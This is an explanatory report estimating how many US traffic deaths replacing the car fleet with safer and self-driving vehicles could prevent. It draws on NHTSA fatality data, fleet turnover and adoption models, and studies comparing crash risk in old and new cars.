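# Lives saved by replacing the US car fleet with safer and self-driving cars, and what each life costs

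## The question, the death toll and the formula

Traffic crashes killed about 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, roughly 100 a day. Over the past two decades carmakers have developed equipment that prevents some of these crashes, from automatic braking to fully self-driving systems. This equipment spreads slowly because cars stay in use for many years. If Americans switched sooner to cars that have it, how many fewer people would die each year, and how much would the country pay for each death avoided?

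Estimating the lives saved and the cost of each requires four quantities: the number of deaths, how fast new cars replace old ones, the safety gain per mile, and the total cost. The number of deaths is the best measured. "Lives saved" means how many fewer people die in a year than would otherwise be expected, so nobody can identify the particular people who were saved.

### Terms

A light vehicle is a passenger car, SUV, van or pickup with a gross vehicle weight rating (the most it may weigh when loaded) of 10,000 pounds or less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets that limit, and its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) uses the term "passenger vehicle" for the same group. A truck above the limit is a heavy truck. The fleet is the roughly 289 million light vehicles registered and in use in the United States.

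Driver assistance means systems that warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for the driving. One example is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5:

- **Levels 0 to 2** are driver assistance. At Level 0 the car may warn or brake in an emergency, at Level 1 it either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the human watches the road.
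- **Level 3** cars drive themselves in some conditions, but a human must take over on request.
- **Level 4** cars do all the driving within set areas or conditions and need no human standing by. This is a driverless car. A robotaxi is a driverless car that a company owns and sells rides in.
- **Level 5** cars would drive themselves anywhere a person could.

A Level 2 system can steer a car along a highway for an hour and still count as driver assistance, because the person in the driver's seat is responsible for what the car does.

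Vehicle miles traveled is the total distance that all vehicles cover in a period, and the fatality rate is deaths per 100 million of those miles. Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles in 2025, and 36,640 people died in crashes. That is a rate of 1.10, or one death for every 91 million miles.

### The toll

The 2025 figures come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). They are projections until the agency finishes coding the year's crash records. For 2024, the agency reported 39,254 deaths and a rate of 1.19. The 2025 rate is the second lowest on record, after 1.08 in 2014.

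Deaths jumped during the pandemic, to 43,230 in 2021, and have now fallen for 15 quarters in a row. They fell by 2,614 from 2024 to 2025 alone, even though miles driven rose by 0.9%. Swings this large make it very hard to measure the effect of any one technology from the national total. They also make estimates of lives saved depend a good deal on the starting year.

Deaths have continued to fall, but more slowly. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimated that 16,750 people died in the first half of the year, down 2.5% from 17,175 a year earlier. The 2026 rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. More people die in the second half of the year than in the first, so doubling the first-half figure would understate the full-year total. If deaths in the second half also fall 2.5%, the 2026 total will be about 35,700.

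NHTSA counts deaths that occur within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council, a safety nonprofit, also counts deaths from crashes off public roads and deaths up to a year after a crash, so its count is higher. For the first half of 2026, the council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports 18,460 deaths, about 10% more than NHTSA's figure. Either count works if a calculation doesn't mix the two, but NHTSA's is better here because the agency's breakdowns by victim and by vehicle use it.

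For 2025 that breakdown is in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026):

| Who died | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants of light vehicles | 22,713 | 20,490 | 56% |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 6,529 | 18% |
| Motorcyclists | 6,228 | 5,758 | 16% |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 1,148 | 3% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 2,130 | 2,715 | 7% |
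| **Total** | **39,254** | **36,640** | |
| *Killed in crashes involving a heavy truck (also counted above)* | *5,340* | *4,982* | *14%* |

"Everyone else" is mostly people in heavy trucks, buses and vehicles of unknown type. The rise in that row looks odd because nearly every other row fell that year. Some of the increase may be deaths in light vehicles that NHTSA has not yet classified, in which case the drop among light-vehicle occupants is a little smaller than it appears.

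### Which deaths a safer car can prevent

Replacing light vehicles can prevent a death only if the crash involved a light vehicle. The 2024 records are detailed enough to determine this for most victims.

Occupants of light vehicles are the easiest case, because a safer car can avoid their crash or protect them in it. But driver assistance does little about some causes of these crashes, such as alcohol. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30% of all traffic deaths in 2024, and 9,078 of the 11,367 impaired drivers NHTSA counted in fatal crashes were driving light vehicles. One reason to expect more from driverless cars is that they replace the drunk driver, while automatic braking leaves him in control.

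Most pedestrian deaths are also preventable in principle. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) breaks down 6,144 of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024 by striking vehicle. Cars and light trucks hit 4,978 of these pedestrians (81%), heavy trucks 375, buses 50, and other or unknown vehicles 741. In about nine in ten of the light-vehicle cases, the front of the vehicle struck the person, so a forward-looking sensor would have a chance of detecting them. NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* describes a similar pattern for cyclists, with light vehicles more likely than heavy trucks or buses to hit them with the front.

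According to NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026), 2,125 of the 5,950 motorcyclists killed in 2024 died in crashes that involved no other vehicle, so safer cars would not have helped them. The other 3,825 died in crashes with at least one other vehicle. Often, a car turns left across the path of an oncoming motorcycle. The other vehicle was turning left in 1,532 of the 3,396 fatal crashes between a motorcycle and one vehicle of another type. A car that detected the motorcycle and waited would prevent many of these crashes.

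Crashes with heavy trucks are the hardest group to handle. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) shows that 3,753 of the 5,340 people killed in them in 2024 were in other vehicles, 920 were in the trucks, and 667 were on foot, on bicycles or otherwise outside any vehicle. In 21% of the fatal two-vehicle crashes, the front of the other vehicle hit the back of the truck, which automatic braking in a car might prevent. In 7%, the truck ran into the back of the other vehicle, and preventing that would take better brakes on the truck. The car's structure helps little in either case, because the heaviest of these trucks weigh 20 to 30 times as much as a car, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* from IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund.

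Perfect light vehicles, in universal use, could have prevented at most 92% of the 2024 deaths. The other 8% is 3,110 people they clearly could not have saved: 2,125 motorcycle riders who crashed alone, 560 truck occupants whose truck crashed alone, and 425 pedestrians struck by heavy trucks or buses. The true number must be higher, since this count leaves out every collision in which a truck or a motorcyclist was wholly at fault.

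### The formula

One multiplication turns the toll into an estimate of lives saved:

**Deaths avoided per year = baseline deaths × share of miles × effectiveness**

If a technology prevents half of all deaths (effectiveness 50%) and vehicles with it drive a tenth of all miles, it avoids 36,640 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1,832 deaths a year. The half and the tenth are round numbers chosen only for illustration.

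*Baseline deaths* are the deaths expected in that year without the change. They must be the same kind of deaths that the effectiveness figure covers. If a braking system prevents a quarter of pedestrian deaths, the baseline is the 6,529 pedestrian deaths, not the total of 36,640.

If a technology is already on the road, the baseline death toll already reflects some of its benefit. The share used in the formula is therefore the *additional* share of miles, and even then the formula slightly underestimates the lives saved. Suppose a system with 20% effectiveness already covers half of all miles, and 10,000 people still die in the kind of crash it addresses. The formula estimates that extending it to the other half would save 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1,000 lives. But there would have been 10,000 ÷ 0.9 = 11,111 deaths without the system, and there would be 8,889 with it everywhere, so extending it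 would actually save 1,111 lives. The correction is negligible for driverless cars because their present share of miles is tiny.

*Share of miles* is the fraction of all vehicle miles traveled that vehicles with the technology drive. It matters more here than their share of registered vehicles because the technology can save lives only while a vehicle is being driven. The two shares can differ a lot. NHTSA reports that heavy trucks make up 5% of registered vehicles and 10% of miles, which works out to about 20,500 miles per truck per year. Motorcycles make up 3% of vehicles and 0.7% of miles, or about 2,400 miles each per year. People also tend to drive newer cars more than old ones, so when a technology is fitted to new cars, its share of miles grows faster than its share of vehicles. The gap is largest for robotaxis. If each robotaxi covered 50,000 miles a year and an ordinary car 10,000,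 robotaxis could be 1% of vehicles and nearly 5% of miles.

Fatality rates also vary by road type and state, but using a share of miles treats every mile as equally dangerous. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 the monthly fatality rate stayed between 0.40 and 0.60 on urban interstates and between 1.52 and 2.08 on rural arterials (main roads other than interstates). Its state projections range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A technology that spreads first on the safer roads will save fewer lives than the formula predicts from the national average.

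*Effectiveness* is the fraction of a stated kind of crash or death that the technology prevents. A system that halves rear-end crashes does not halve all deaths, because many people die in other kinds of crash and the system may prevent minor crashes better than fatal ones. Measured effectiveness varies widely between technologies and is much less certain for deaths than for crashes.

Collisions between vehicles add a smaller uncertainty. If a tenth of cars have a technology, 19% of two-car collisions involve at least one equipped car (1 − 0.9²). The formula applies the technology's benefit to a tenth of collisions, which is about right if an equipped car can prevent only the crashes it would have caused. If it can also avoid crashes that other drivers would cause, early adopters save more lives than the formula shows.

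### The claim of 300,000 lives a decade

A widely repeated claim from 2015 makes a good test. Nextgov's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save 300,000 Lives Per Decade in America* starts from the 32,719 people who died in traffic crashes in 2013. Researchers had estimated that driverless cars could cut deaths by up to 90%, which would save up to 32,719 × 0.90 = 29,447 lives a year, or 294,470 in ten years.

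In full, the calculation is 32,719 × 100% × 90%. The original omits the middle factor, the share of miles driven by driverless cars, which is the same as setting it to 100%. For the total to hold in the ten years after 2015, driverless cars would have had to drive every mile in the country from the first day. Nextgov did write that the 90% cut might come "by midcentury" and that it depended on widespread adoption. The headline number makes sense for a decade that begins once adoption is complete, but most readers will have assumed it meant the next decade.

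A gradual start makes the estimate much smaller. If the share of miles driven by driverless cars had risen in a straight line from zero in 2015 to 100% in 2050, it would have averaged 14% over the first ten years. That would have saved about 42,000 lives, a seventh of the headline figure. Even this estimate is far too optimistic, because driverless cars drove too few miles from 2016 through 2025 to make a visible difference to the number of deaths, which adds up to 390,346 in NHTSA's annual figures.

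The baseline was wrong too, in the other direction. Ten years at the 2013 level would have meant 327,190 deaths, and the actual number was 19% higher. The 90% was the top of a forecast range. Since 8% of deaths are ones that no light vehicle can prevent, driverless cars would have to prevent about 98% of the rest to cut the whole 2024 toll by 90%. Nextgov also quoted Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, transportation researchers at the University of Michigan, who thought safety "might actually worsen" for conventional vehicles while they shared the road with driverless ones.

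The claim also left out the cost of the cars. Nextgov compared the lives saved with those saved by vaccines and anti-smoking efforts, but the only dollar figure in its article is a benefit of up to $190 billion a year in avoided health-care costs. A vaccine dose costs far less than a car, so the comparison means little without a figure for the extra spending per death avoided.

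## How quickly American cars are replaced

The average light vehicle in the United States is about 13 years old, a record. If carmakers put a new safety feature in every new car starting tomorrow, more than half of the cars on the road would still lack it ten years later. Fleet turnover, the replacement of old vehicles by new ones, limits how fast the share of miles in the formula for lives saved can grow. Published counts of sales, scrappage and vehicle age are enough for a reasonable estimate of that limit.

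### Age, sales and scrappage

*U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), from S&P Global Mobility, which compiles registration data, puts the number of light vehicles in use at 289 million, 3 million more than a year earlier. Buyers registered just over 16 million new ones in 2024, the first year above 16 million since 2019. The scrappage rate, the share of the fleet that leaves use for good in a year, was 4.5%, or about 13 million vehicles.

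The average age of American cars was 12.8 years in 2025 and has since risen. The Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제 (2026), citing Japan's Nikkei, gives 13 years for early 2026, up from 12.1 in 2021 and 10.4 in 2008. Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* takes its figure from the Auto Care Association, a trade group for parts and repair businesses.

In 2025 the average passenger car was 14.5 years old, and the average light truck, a category that includes SUVs and pickups, was 11.9. Buyers have moved to SUVs and pickups, so fewer new cars enter the fleet to lower the average age of cars, and the number of cars in use has dropped below 100 million for the first time since the 1970s. Weighting the two averages by millions of vehicles in use gives the overall average: (100 × 14.5 + 189 × 11.9) ÷ 289 = 12.8 years.

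The average age of cars also varies by state. The Wall Street Journal (2026) cites 2024 S&P data that put it at 18 years in Montana and 11 in Texas. A feature that appears only on new cars will become common in Montana years later than in Texas.

Sales are unlikely to speed up replacement soon. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million new vehicles in 2026. At that rate, new vehicles make up about 5.5% of the fleet each year (16 ÷ 289), and anything that comes only with a new car can't spread faster than that. Replacing all 289 million vehicles would take 18 years, even if owners always scrapped the oldest first.

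### Why the fleet has aged

Cars last longer than they used to. Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) reports that scrappage rates averaged about one-fifth lower from 2015 to 2025 than in the previous 15 years, according to the research firm Lang Marketing. The firm calculates that about 22 million cars and light trucks would have been scrapped at the earlier rate but were not. That is equal to 7 or 8% of today's fleet.

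The cost of buying a new car is the other long-running cause of slow replacement. New cars now cost more than $52,000 on average (Kirchner 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*), and high interest rates add to the monthly payment. Many owners would rather pay for repairs. The Wall Street Journal interviewed a Massachusetts man who drives a 2001 Honda Accord with more than 280,000 miles and doubts that a new car could save him the $800 a month it would cost. The Journal also found owners who could easily afford a new car but didn't want one because their old car still worked.

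New-vehicle sales were weak from 2020 to 2022, when factories closed and carmakers ran short of computer chips. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization of IIHS that studies insurance claims, tracks new registrations in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). Registrations fell 22% in 2020, recovered to 4% below the 2019 level in 2021, then fell 11% in 2022, to about 15% below 2019. Over the three years, the shortfall added up to about 40% of a year's sales at the 2019 pace, or roughly 6.5 million vehicles.

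The shortage also slowed scrappage, because people who couldn't find a new car kept their old one. CBT News' *The average age of vehicles in operation rises to 12.2 years* gives a scrappage rate of 4.2% for that period, or 11 million vehicles, the lowest in 20 years.

The pandemic drop in car sales explains 0.2 to 0.4 years of the increase in the fleet's average age, which has risen by more than two years since 2008. The 6.5 million cars missing because of the pandemic would have been about 4 years old in 2025, and adding them to the fleet would have lowered the average from 12.8 years to 12.6. If each had also replaced a 20-year-old car, the average would have been about 12.4. The rest of the increase comes mainly from owners keeping cars longer, which a return to normal sales wouldn't reverse.

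### A model of fleet turnover

The size of the fleet follows a simple rule:

**Next year's fleet = this year's fleet + sales − scrappage**

The US fleet began 2024 at 286 million vehicles, gained 16 million and lost 13 million, ending the year at 289 million. If annual sales stay at 16 million and 4.5% of the fleet is scrapped each year, the total would reach 292 million at the start of 2026 and 295 million at the start of 2027, and pass 301 million during 2029. The Auto Care Association also expects more than 301 million within three years.

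To calculate how many of those vehicles have a given feature, the model also uses a survival curve, which gives the fraction of new cars still in use at each age. The Highway Loss Data Institute derives its curve from registrations. For each model year, it compares the number of vehicles registered in one year with the number registered the year before, then averages the declines at each age over 30 years of data. It also assumes that these declines get slightly smaller with each new model year, because cars keep getting more durable.

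The average vehicle in use is 13 years old, but the average lifespan is longer because most of those vehicles have years left. Dividing the fleet of 289 million by the 13 million vehicles that leave the road each year gives a lifespan of about 22 years, while dividing it by the 16 million sold each year gives about 18. The estimates differ because the fleet is growing, and the true average is probably near 20.

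The following curve agrees well with the published totals:

**Fraction still in use at age *a* = exp(−(*a* ÷ 22)^1.8)**

Engineers often use this type of formula (a Weibull curve) for equipment that fails more often as it ages. Under this one, of every 100 new cars, 93 are still in use after 5 years, 79 after 10, 61 after 15, 43 after 20, 28 after 25 and 17 after 30. The average lifespan is 19.6 years. With steady sales of 16 million a year, the average age of vehicles in use would be 13.0 years, and about 112 million would be 6 to 14 years old. 헤럴드경제 reports an average age of 13 years and just over 110 million vehicles in that age range.

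This curve is fitted to totals rather than measurements of individual cars, so its results are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. It implies that the fleet would level off at about 313 million (16 million × 19.6) if sales stayed at 16 million a year. The current fleet is smaller partly because sales were below 16 million in several recent years.

### If every new car had the feature from 2027

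Suppose every light vehicle sold from January 2027 on has some new safety feature, and no older vehicle ever gets it. At the end of 2027, 16 million vehicles have the feature, or 5% of a fleet of 313 million. The number rises to 32 million at the end of 2028, 48 million in 2029, 63 million in 2030 and 78 million in 2031. The share of the fleet with the feature rises by 5 percentage points a year because owners scrap very few cars that new.

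Growth then slows because some of each year's sales replace vehicles that already have the feature. It averages 3.6 points a year between the tenth and fifteenth years, and 2.6 points a year between the fifteenth and twentieth.

The table's shares of miles are calculated from shares of vehicles, using the illustrative assumption that a vehicle's annual mileage falls by 4% with each year of age. At that rate, a ten-year-old car covers about two-thirds as many miles a year as a new one.

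| End of year | Years since start | Vehicles with the feature | Share of the fleet | Share of light-vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 | 78 million | 25% | 36% |
| 2036 | 10 | 147 million | 47% | 61% |
| 2041 | 15 | 203 million | 65% | 78% |
| 2046 | 20 | 244 million | 78% | 89% |

After ten years, the share of miles is 14 percentage points higher than the share of vehicles. The gap depends on how quickly mileage is assumed to fall. The ten-year share of miles would be 55% if mileage fell by only 2% a year, and 68% if it fell by 6%.

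These are shares of light-vehicle miles. Heavy trucks and motorcycles account for about 11% of all vehicle miles, so 61% of light-vehicle miles is about 55% of the national total.

The fleet of 313 million in this example is slightly larger than the real fleet will be in the early years. Dividing by 300 million instead would raise the five-year share of vehicles from 25% to 26%.

### What a slow phase-in adds

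Carmakers almost never add a feature to every model at once. They usually put it on expensive models first, then offer it as an option on cheaper ones, and make it standard later.

If instead 10% of new vehicles have the feature in 2027, 20% in 2028, and so on up to 100% in 2036, only 8% of the fleet has it after five years. The share is 27% after ten years, 48% after fifteen and 66% after twenty. From the tenth year on, each share is close to the share five years earlier in the all-at-once case. A phase-in that adds the same percentage each year delays the feature's spread through the fleet by about half the length of the phase-in.

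The effect on miles is just as large. At the end of 2036, vehicles with the feature would account for 37% of light-vehicle miles instead of 61%. A carmaker can narrow that gap by making the feature standard on its cheaper models sooner, even if no one buys a car earlier than planned.

### How earlier safety features spread

Real phase-ins have taken longer than ten years. The Highway Loss Data Institute combines a database of which models have which features with registration counts, and estimates how many buyers chose a feature where it was optional. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is the oldest of the features in this table:

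| Feature | First model year | On all or nearly all new vehicles | Share of the fleet in 2023 | Forecast to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 2011 (law) | 80%* | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 2018 (law) | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 2022–23 (pledge) | 28% | 2045 |
| Automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | Not yet in 2023 | 21% | 2046 |
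| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | Not yet in 2023 | 5% | After 2050 |

*\*Includes vehicles on which stability control was only an option. The other shares estimate how many vehicles actually have the feature.*

Each feature in the top three rows took 16 or 17 years to spread from the first model to nearly all new vehicles, and the institute expects each to take another 22 or 23 years to reach 95% of the fleet. The whole process takes nearly 40 years.

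A legal requirement comes late in the spread of a safety feature. Stability control became compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011. In the turnover model, vehicles from model years 2012 to 2023 make up 171 million of the 286 million in use at the end of 2023, or 60%. The institute puts the share of vehicles with stability control that year at 80%, so about a quarter of the vehicles it counts predate the requirement. The law extended stability control to the last models without it, but most of the early spread was voluntary.

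Automatic emergency braking spread through a pledge instead. Twenty carmakers agreed with NHTSA and IIHS to put it on nearly all their light vehicles. About half of the vehicles they built from September 2017 through August 2018 had it, up from less than a third the year before, according to Automotive Fleet's *Four Automakers Add Automatic Braking to 90% of New Vehicles*; the dates come from CollisionWeek's *10 Manufacturers Report More than 50% of 2018 Vehicles Had Automatic Emergency* (2019). All twenty had kept the promise by August 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024).

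As a result, the equipped share of the fleet rose quickly, from 8% in 2019 (according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's 2020 edition of the same forecast) to 18% in 2021 and 28% in 2023. That is about 5 percentage points a year, close to the most that annual sales of 16 million allow. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (Goodall, 2024) puts the usual gain at 2 to 4 points a year.

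### Checking the model and the forecasts

The turnover model can also be tested against data on automatic braking. Suppose 15% of new vehicles had it in 2016, 30% in 2017 and 50% in 2018, and the share then rose by 9 points a year to 95% in 2023. After scrappage, the vehicles with automatic braking would equal 4.6 years of new-vehicle sales, or 74 million of the 286 million vehicles in the fleet. That is 26%, compared with the institute's estimate of 28%.

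Extending the calculation to the end of 2028, with the feature on 97% of new vehicles, puts it on 141 million of 300 million vehicles, or 47%. The institute forecasts 51%. The model spreads the feature a little too slowly, but the difference is too small to change any conclusion about lives saved.

The institute's own forecasts have a good record over short periods. Goodall found that its 2018 forecasts for 2022 closely matched its later estimates for that year, even for features whose share of the fleet had grown fivefold. The 2020 edition slightly underestimated the spread of automatic braking. It forecast that 25 to 30% of the fleet would have the feature by 2024, but the share had already reached 28% in 2023.

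More recent editions agree closely. The Highway Loss Data Institute's 2022 edition forecast that 43% of the fleet would have automatic braking in 2026, the 2023 edition forecast 47% in 2027, and the 2024 edition forecast 51% in 2028. According to the National Safety Council, the 2025 edition forecasts 55% in 2029, along with 78% for rear cameras and 24% for adaptive cruise control with lane centering. So in late 2026, twenty years after the first cars with automatic braking, more than half of the fleet probably still lacks it.

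Forecasts of when a feature will reach 95% of the fleet are much less certain. The institute points out that no feature has reached 100%, so it has no past case to show how the last cars without a feature disappear. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported an early estimate that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95%, in about 2029, but the current estimate is 2034.

The turnover model is even slower, taking about 33 years to reach 95% even if every new car had the feature from the start. Part of the difference is the head start that real features get from early adopters, and part is probably that the fitted curve keeps too many very old cars in use. The difference hardly affects the number of lives saved, because old cars are driven so little. In the model, vehicles more than 25 years old make up 13% of the fleet but account for less than 6% of the miles driven.

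A car may have a feature that is switched off. Goodall cites a 2016 study of cars brought in for service at 14 dealerships around Washington, D.C. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars that had it, and adaptive cruise control in 57%. In 2023, 28% of vehicles had automatic braking, so at that rate about 26% had it switched on. The reduction is far larger for features that drivers must choose to use, and even a car with adaptive cruise control switched on may travel most of its miles without using it.

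Federal law will also require automatic braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a deadline of September 2029 for most new light vehicles and a year later for small-volume manufacturers. If carmakers waited until the deadline to comply, compliant vehicles would make up about 47% of the fleet in 2039 and 78% in 2049, according to the model. The fleet would reach those shares sooner if some vehicles met the standard early.

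## How much safer a newer car is

Replacing an old car with a new one makes the occupants safer even if the new car has no automation. In fatal crashes, drivers of cars more than 15 years old are nearly twice as likely to die as drivers of cars 5 years old or newer. In the most recent study, adjusting for differences between the drivers removes about two-thirds of this excess risk. The most important difference is probably seat belt use.

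### What improves between model years

In a frontal crash, the front of the car crumples so that the people inside stop over a longer distance. Their average deceleration is the speed squared divided by twice the stopping distance. For illustration, if they stop from 40 mph, the speed IIHS uses in its front crash tests, their average deceleration is 41 times the acceleration of gravity over 0.4 meters and 27 times over 0.6 meters. The cabin has to keep its shape while the front collapses, and carmakers have strengthened both the cabin and the roof.

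Seat belts have improved too. Pretensioners tighten the belt as the crash begins, and load limiters then let it out slightly, which reduces the force on the ribs. Reminders that chime until people buckle up increase belt use. Front and side airbags cushion the head and chest.

The benefit of electronic stability control is easiest to see in rollovers. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), single-vehicle rollovers killed 24 drivers per million registered SUVs aged 1 to 3 years in 2005, 3 in 2010 and 4 in 2024. The driver death rate for these SUVs in all crashes fell from 56 to 20 per million between 2005 and 2010, and the decline in these rollover deaths accounts for more than half of that drop. Stronger roofs probably also helped, and the recession reduced most kinds of crash deaths in those years.

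For all light vehicles aged 1 to 3 years, the rate fell from 170 driver deaths per million in 1978 to 89 in 2000 and 32 in 2014. It then rose to 43 in 2021 and was 36 in 2024, so by this measure new cars have not become safer in ten years. The rate also depends on how people drive, and driving grew more dangerous during the pandemic; car designs have not become worse. Still, the improvement from a 2014 car to a 2024 car looks small compared with the improvement from 2000 to 2014.

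Newer designs also prevent some crashes. NHTSA's *How Vehicle Age and Model Year Relate to Driver Injury Severity* (2013) cites an agency estimate that a new car's chance of crashing in 100,000 miles fell from 30% for model year 2000 to 25% for model year 2008. The chance of escaping a crash uninjured rose from 79% to 82%. The agency estimated that these improvements saved 2,000 lives in 2008.

### Separating design from age

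An old car may be more dangerous because of its design or because of wear, rust and missed repairs. The cause affects how long replacing the car helps, because a better design lasts as long as the new car does, but the advantage in condition fades as the new car ages.

Records from a single year can't separate the effects of a car's model year and its age, because every 2010 model is the same age that year. NHTSA therefore combined seven years of records, from 2005 to 2011. They cover 251,826 drivers of light vehicles in fatal crashes, of whom 117,957 died. The agency left out surviving drivers in single-vehicle crashes that killed only a pedestrian.

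The raw percentages show both effects. Among drivers of 2003 to 2007 models, the share who died rose as the vehicles aged, even though the design was the same, from 39% at up to 3 years old to 42% at 4 to 7 and 46% at 8 to 11. Among drivers of vehicles 12 to 14 years old, 50% died in 1998 to 2002 models and 55% in 1985 to 1992 models.

NHTSA then used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The factors included belt use, alcohol, speeding, the driver's age, the point of impact and whether the road was rural. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the number of drivers who died divided by the number who survived:

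| Vehicle age | Odds of death (0–3 years = 1) | Model year | Odds of death (2008–2012 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 years | 1.10 | 2003–2007 | 1.20 |
| 8–11 years | 1.19 | 1998–2002 | 1.32 |
| 12–14 years | 1.32 | 1993–1997 | 1.41 |
| 15–17 years | 1.50 | 1985–1992 | 1.76 |
| 18 years or more | 1.71 | | |

NHTSA describes the 1.71 as "71 percent more likely" to die, which is too high because 1.71 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 35 of every 100 drivers die in the newest vehicles, the odds of dying are 35 ÷ 65 = 0.54. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.92 in the older vehicles, or 48 deaths per 100 drivers, which is 37% more.

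But a very old car has both disadvantages. A driver's odds of dying in a 1985 to 1992 model aged 18 years or more are 1.71 × 1.76 = 3.0 times those in a nearly new 2008 to 2012 model. That comes to about 62 deaths per 100 drivers instead of 35, or 1.8 times the risk.

The split between age and design is less certain than the total. A car's model year plus its age equals the year of the crash, so separating their effects requires assuming that the crash year itself makes no difference. The age effect may also reflect changes in drivers as well as the car's mechanical condition, because cars change hands as they get older, and the third owner of a 2005 car may drive it differently from the first.

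### Newer studies of old cars

NHTSA's *Passenger Vehicle Occupant Injury Severity by Vehicle Age and Model Year* (2018) covers all occupants, not only drivers. In fatal crashes from 2012 to 2016, 27% of the people in vehicles up to 3 years old died, compared with 50% of those in vehicles 18 or older. The agency did not adjust for differences between the people or the crashes.

Fatal-crash records have a serious weakness for comparing the safety of old and new cars, because they include a crash only if somebody dies. Suppose 100 people driving alone in old cars hit trees and 60 die, while 100 in new cars hit trees and 40 die. The records would contain 60 old cars and 40 new ones, all with dead drivers, so new cars would appear to offer no extra protection. Single-vehicle crashes account for 43% of occupant deaths, so this problem probably makes the measured safety gap between old and new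 cars too small.

NHTSA's *The Relationship Between Passenger Vehicle Occupant Injury Outcomes and Vehicle Age* (2020) avoids it by using a national sample of all crashes that police reported from 2012 to 2017. Deaths are rare in such a sample, so the agency counted severe injuries, which include deaths. In vehicles 1 to 6 years old, 1.20% of occupants suffered one, compared with 2.20% in vehicles over 15. After adjustment, the odds were 1.23 times as high in vehicles over 15 for a given model year, and 1.15 times as high in 1995 to 2011 models as in 2012 to 2018 models. Most of the vehicles over 15 belonged to that 1995 to 2011 group, so their combined ratio is 1.23 × 1.15 = 1.41. (When an outcome is this rare, odds and risks are almost the same.)

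In *Vehicle Age and Driver Assistance Technologies in Fatal Crashes*, Zhang, Rundus and colleagues (2025) used fatal-crash records from 2016 to 2021 to study 81,145 drivers aged 15 to 18 or 31 to 55. Drivers of vehicles over 15 years old were 1.88 times as likely to die as drivers of vehicles 5 years old or newer. After adjustment for belt use, sex, driver age group and crash year, the ratio was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.34). For vehicles 6 to 15 years old, the same adjustment lowered the ratio from 1.40 to 1.19.

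| Study | Outcome and crash years | Old vehicles compared with new | Raw risk ratio | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2013 | Driver death in fatal crashes, 2005–2011 | 18 or more years, 1985–1992 models, with 0–3 years, 2008–2012 models | — | About 1.8 |
| NHTSA, 2018 | Occupant death in fatal crashes, 2012–2016 | 18 or more years with 0–3 | 1.85 | — |
| NHTSA, 2020 | Severe injury in all reported crashes, 2012–2017 | Over 15 years with 1–6 | 1.83 | About 1.4 |
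| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Driver death in fatal crashes, 2016–2021 | Over 15 years with 5 or less | 1.88 | 1.31 |

The adjusted ratio is highest in the earliest data, partly because that row compares the most extreme vehicles. Another likely reason is that many of the old cars in those crashes were built in the 1980s, before airbags were common. Most cars over 15 years old on the road today were built in the 2000s.

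### Why the raw gap overstates the benefit of replacement

In 2025, according to NHTSA, 12,980 occupants died in light vehicles at least 10 years old and 7,510 died in newer ones. The older vehicles had 63% of the deaths, but vehicles more than 10 years old make only 40% of trips, according to a survey by the motoring club AAA. That is about 2.6 times as many deaths per trip. If the cars accounted for the whole difference, making every older vehicle as safe as the newer ones would save about 8,000 people a year.

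Much of that difference comes from who drives older cars and where they drive. Teenagers, people with less education and people outside the Northeast are more likely to drive older vehicles, according to AAA's *Back on the Road, But Safer?* In the crashes that Zhang and colleagues studied, 27.6% of the teenagers were in vehicles more than 15 years old, compared with 22.8% of the middle-aged drivers. Old cars are also cheap, so people with little money drive more of them, and the average vehicle age is high in rural states such as Montana. In NHTSA's 2013 analysis of fatal crashes, a driver's odds of dying were 1.42 times as high in a rural crash as in an urban one.

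Seat belt use is the most important difference that researchers can measure. Of the factors Zhang and colleagues adjusted for, it was the only one strongly linked to death, and belted drivers were 0.37 times as likely to die as unbelted ones. Belt use probably explains most of the drop from 1.88 to 1.31. A new car also does little to protect unbelted drivers. In NHTSA's 2013 data, the share of belted drivers who died rose from 26% in cars less than a year old to 47% in cars 21 or older. Among unbelted drivers, the share was 72% in the newest cars and between 76% and 78% in cars aged 3 to 19.

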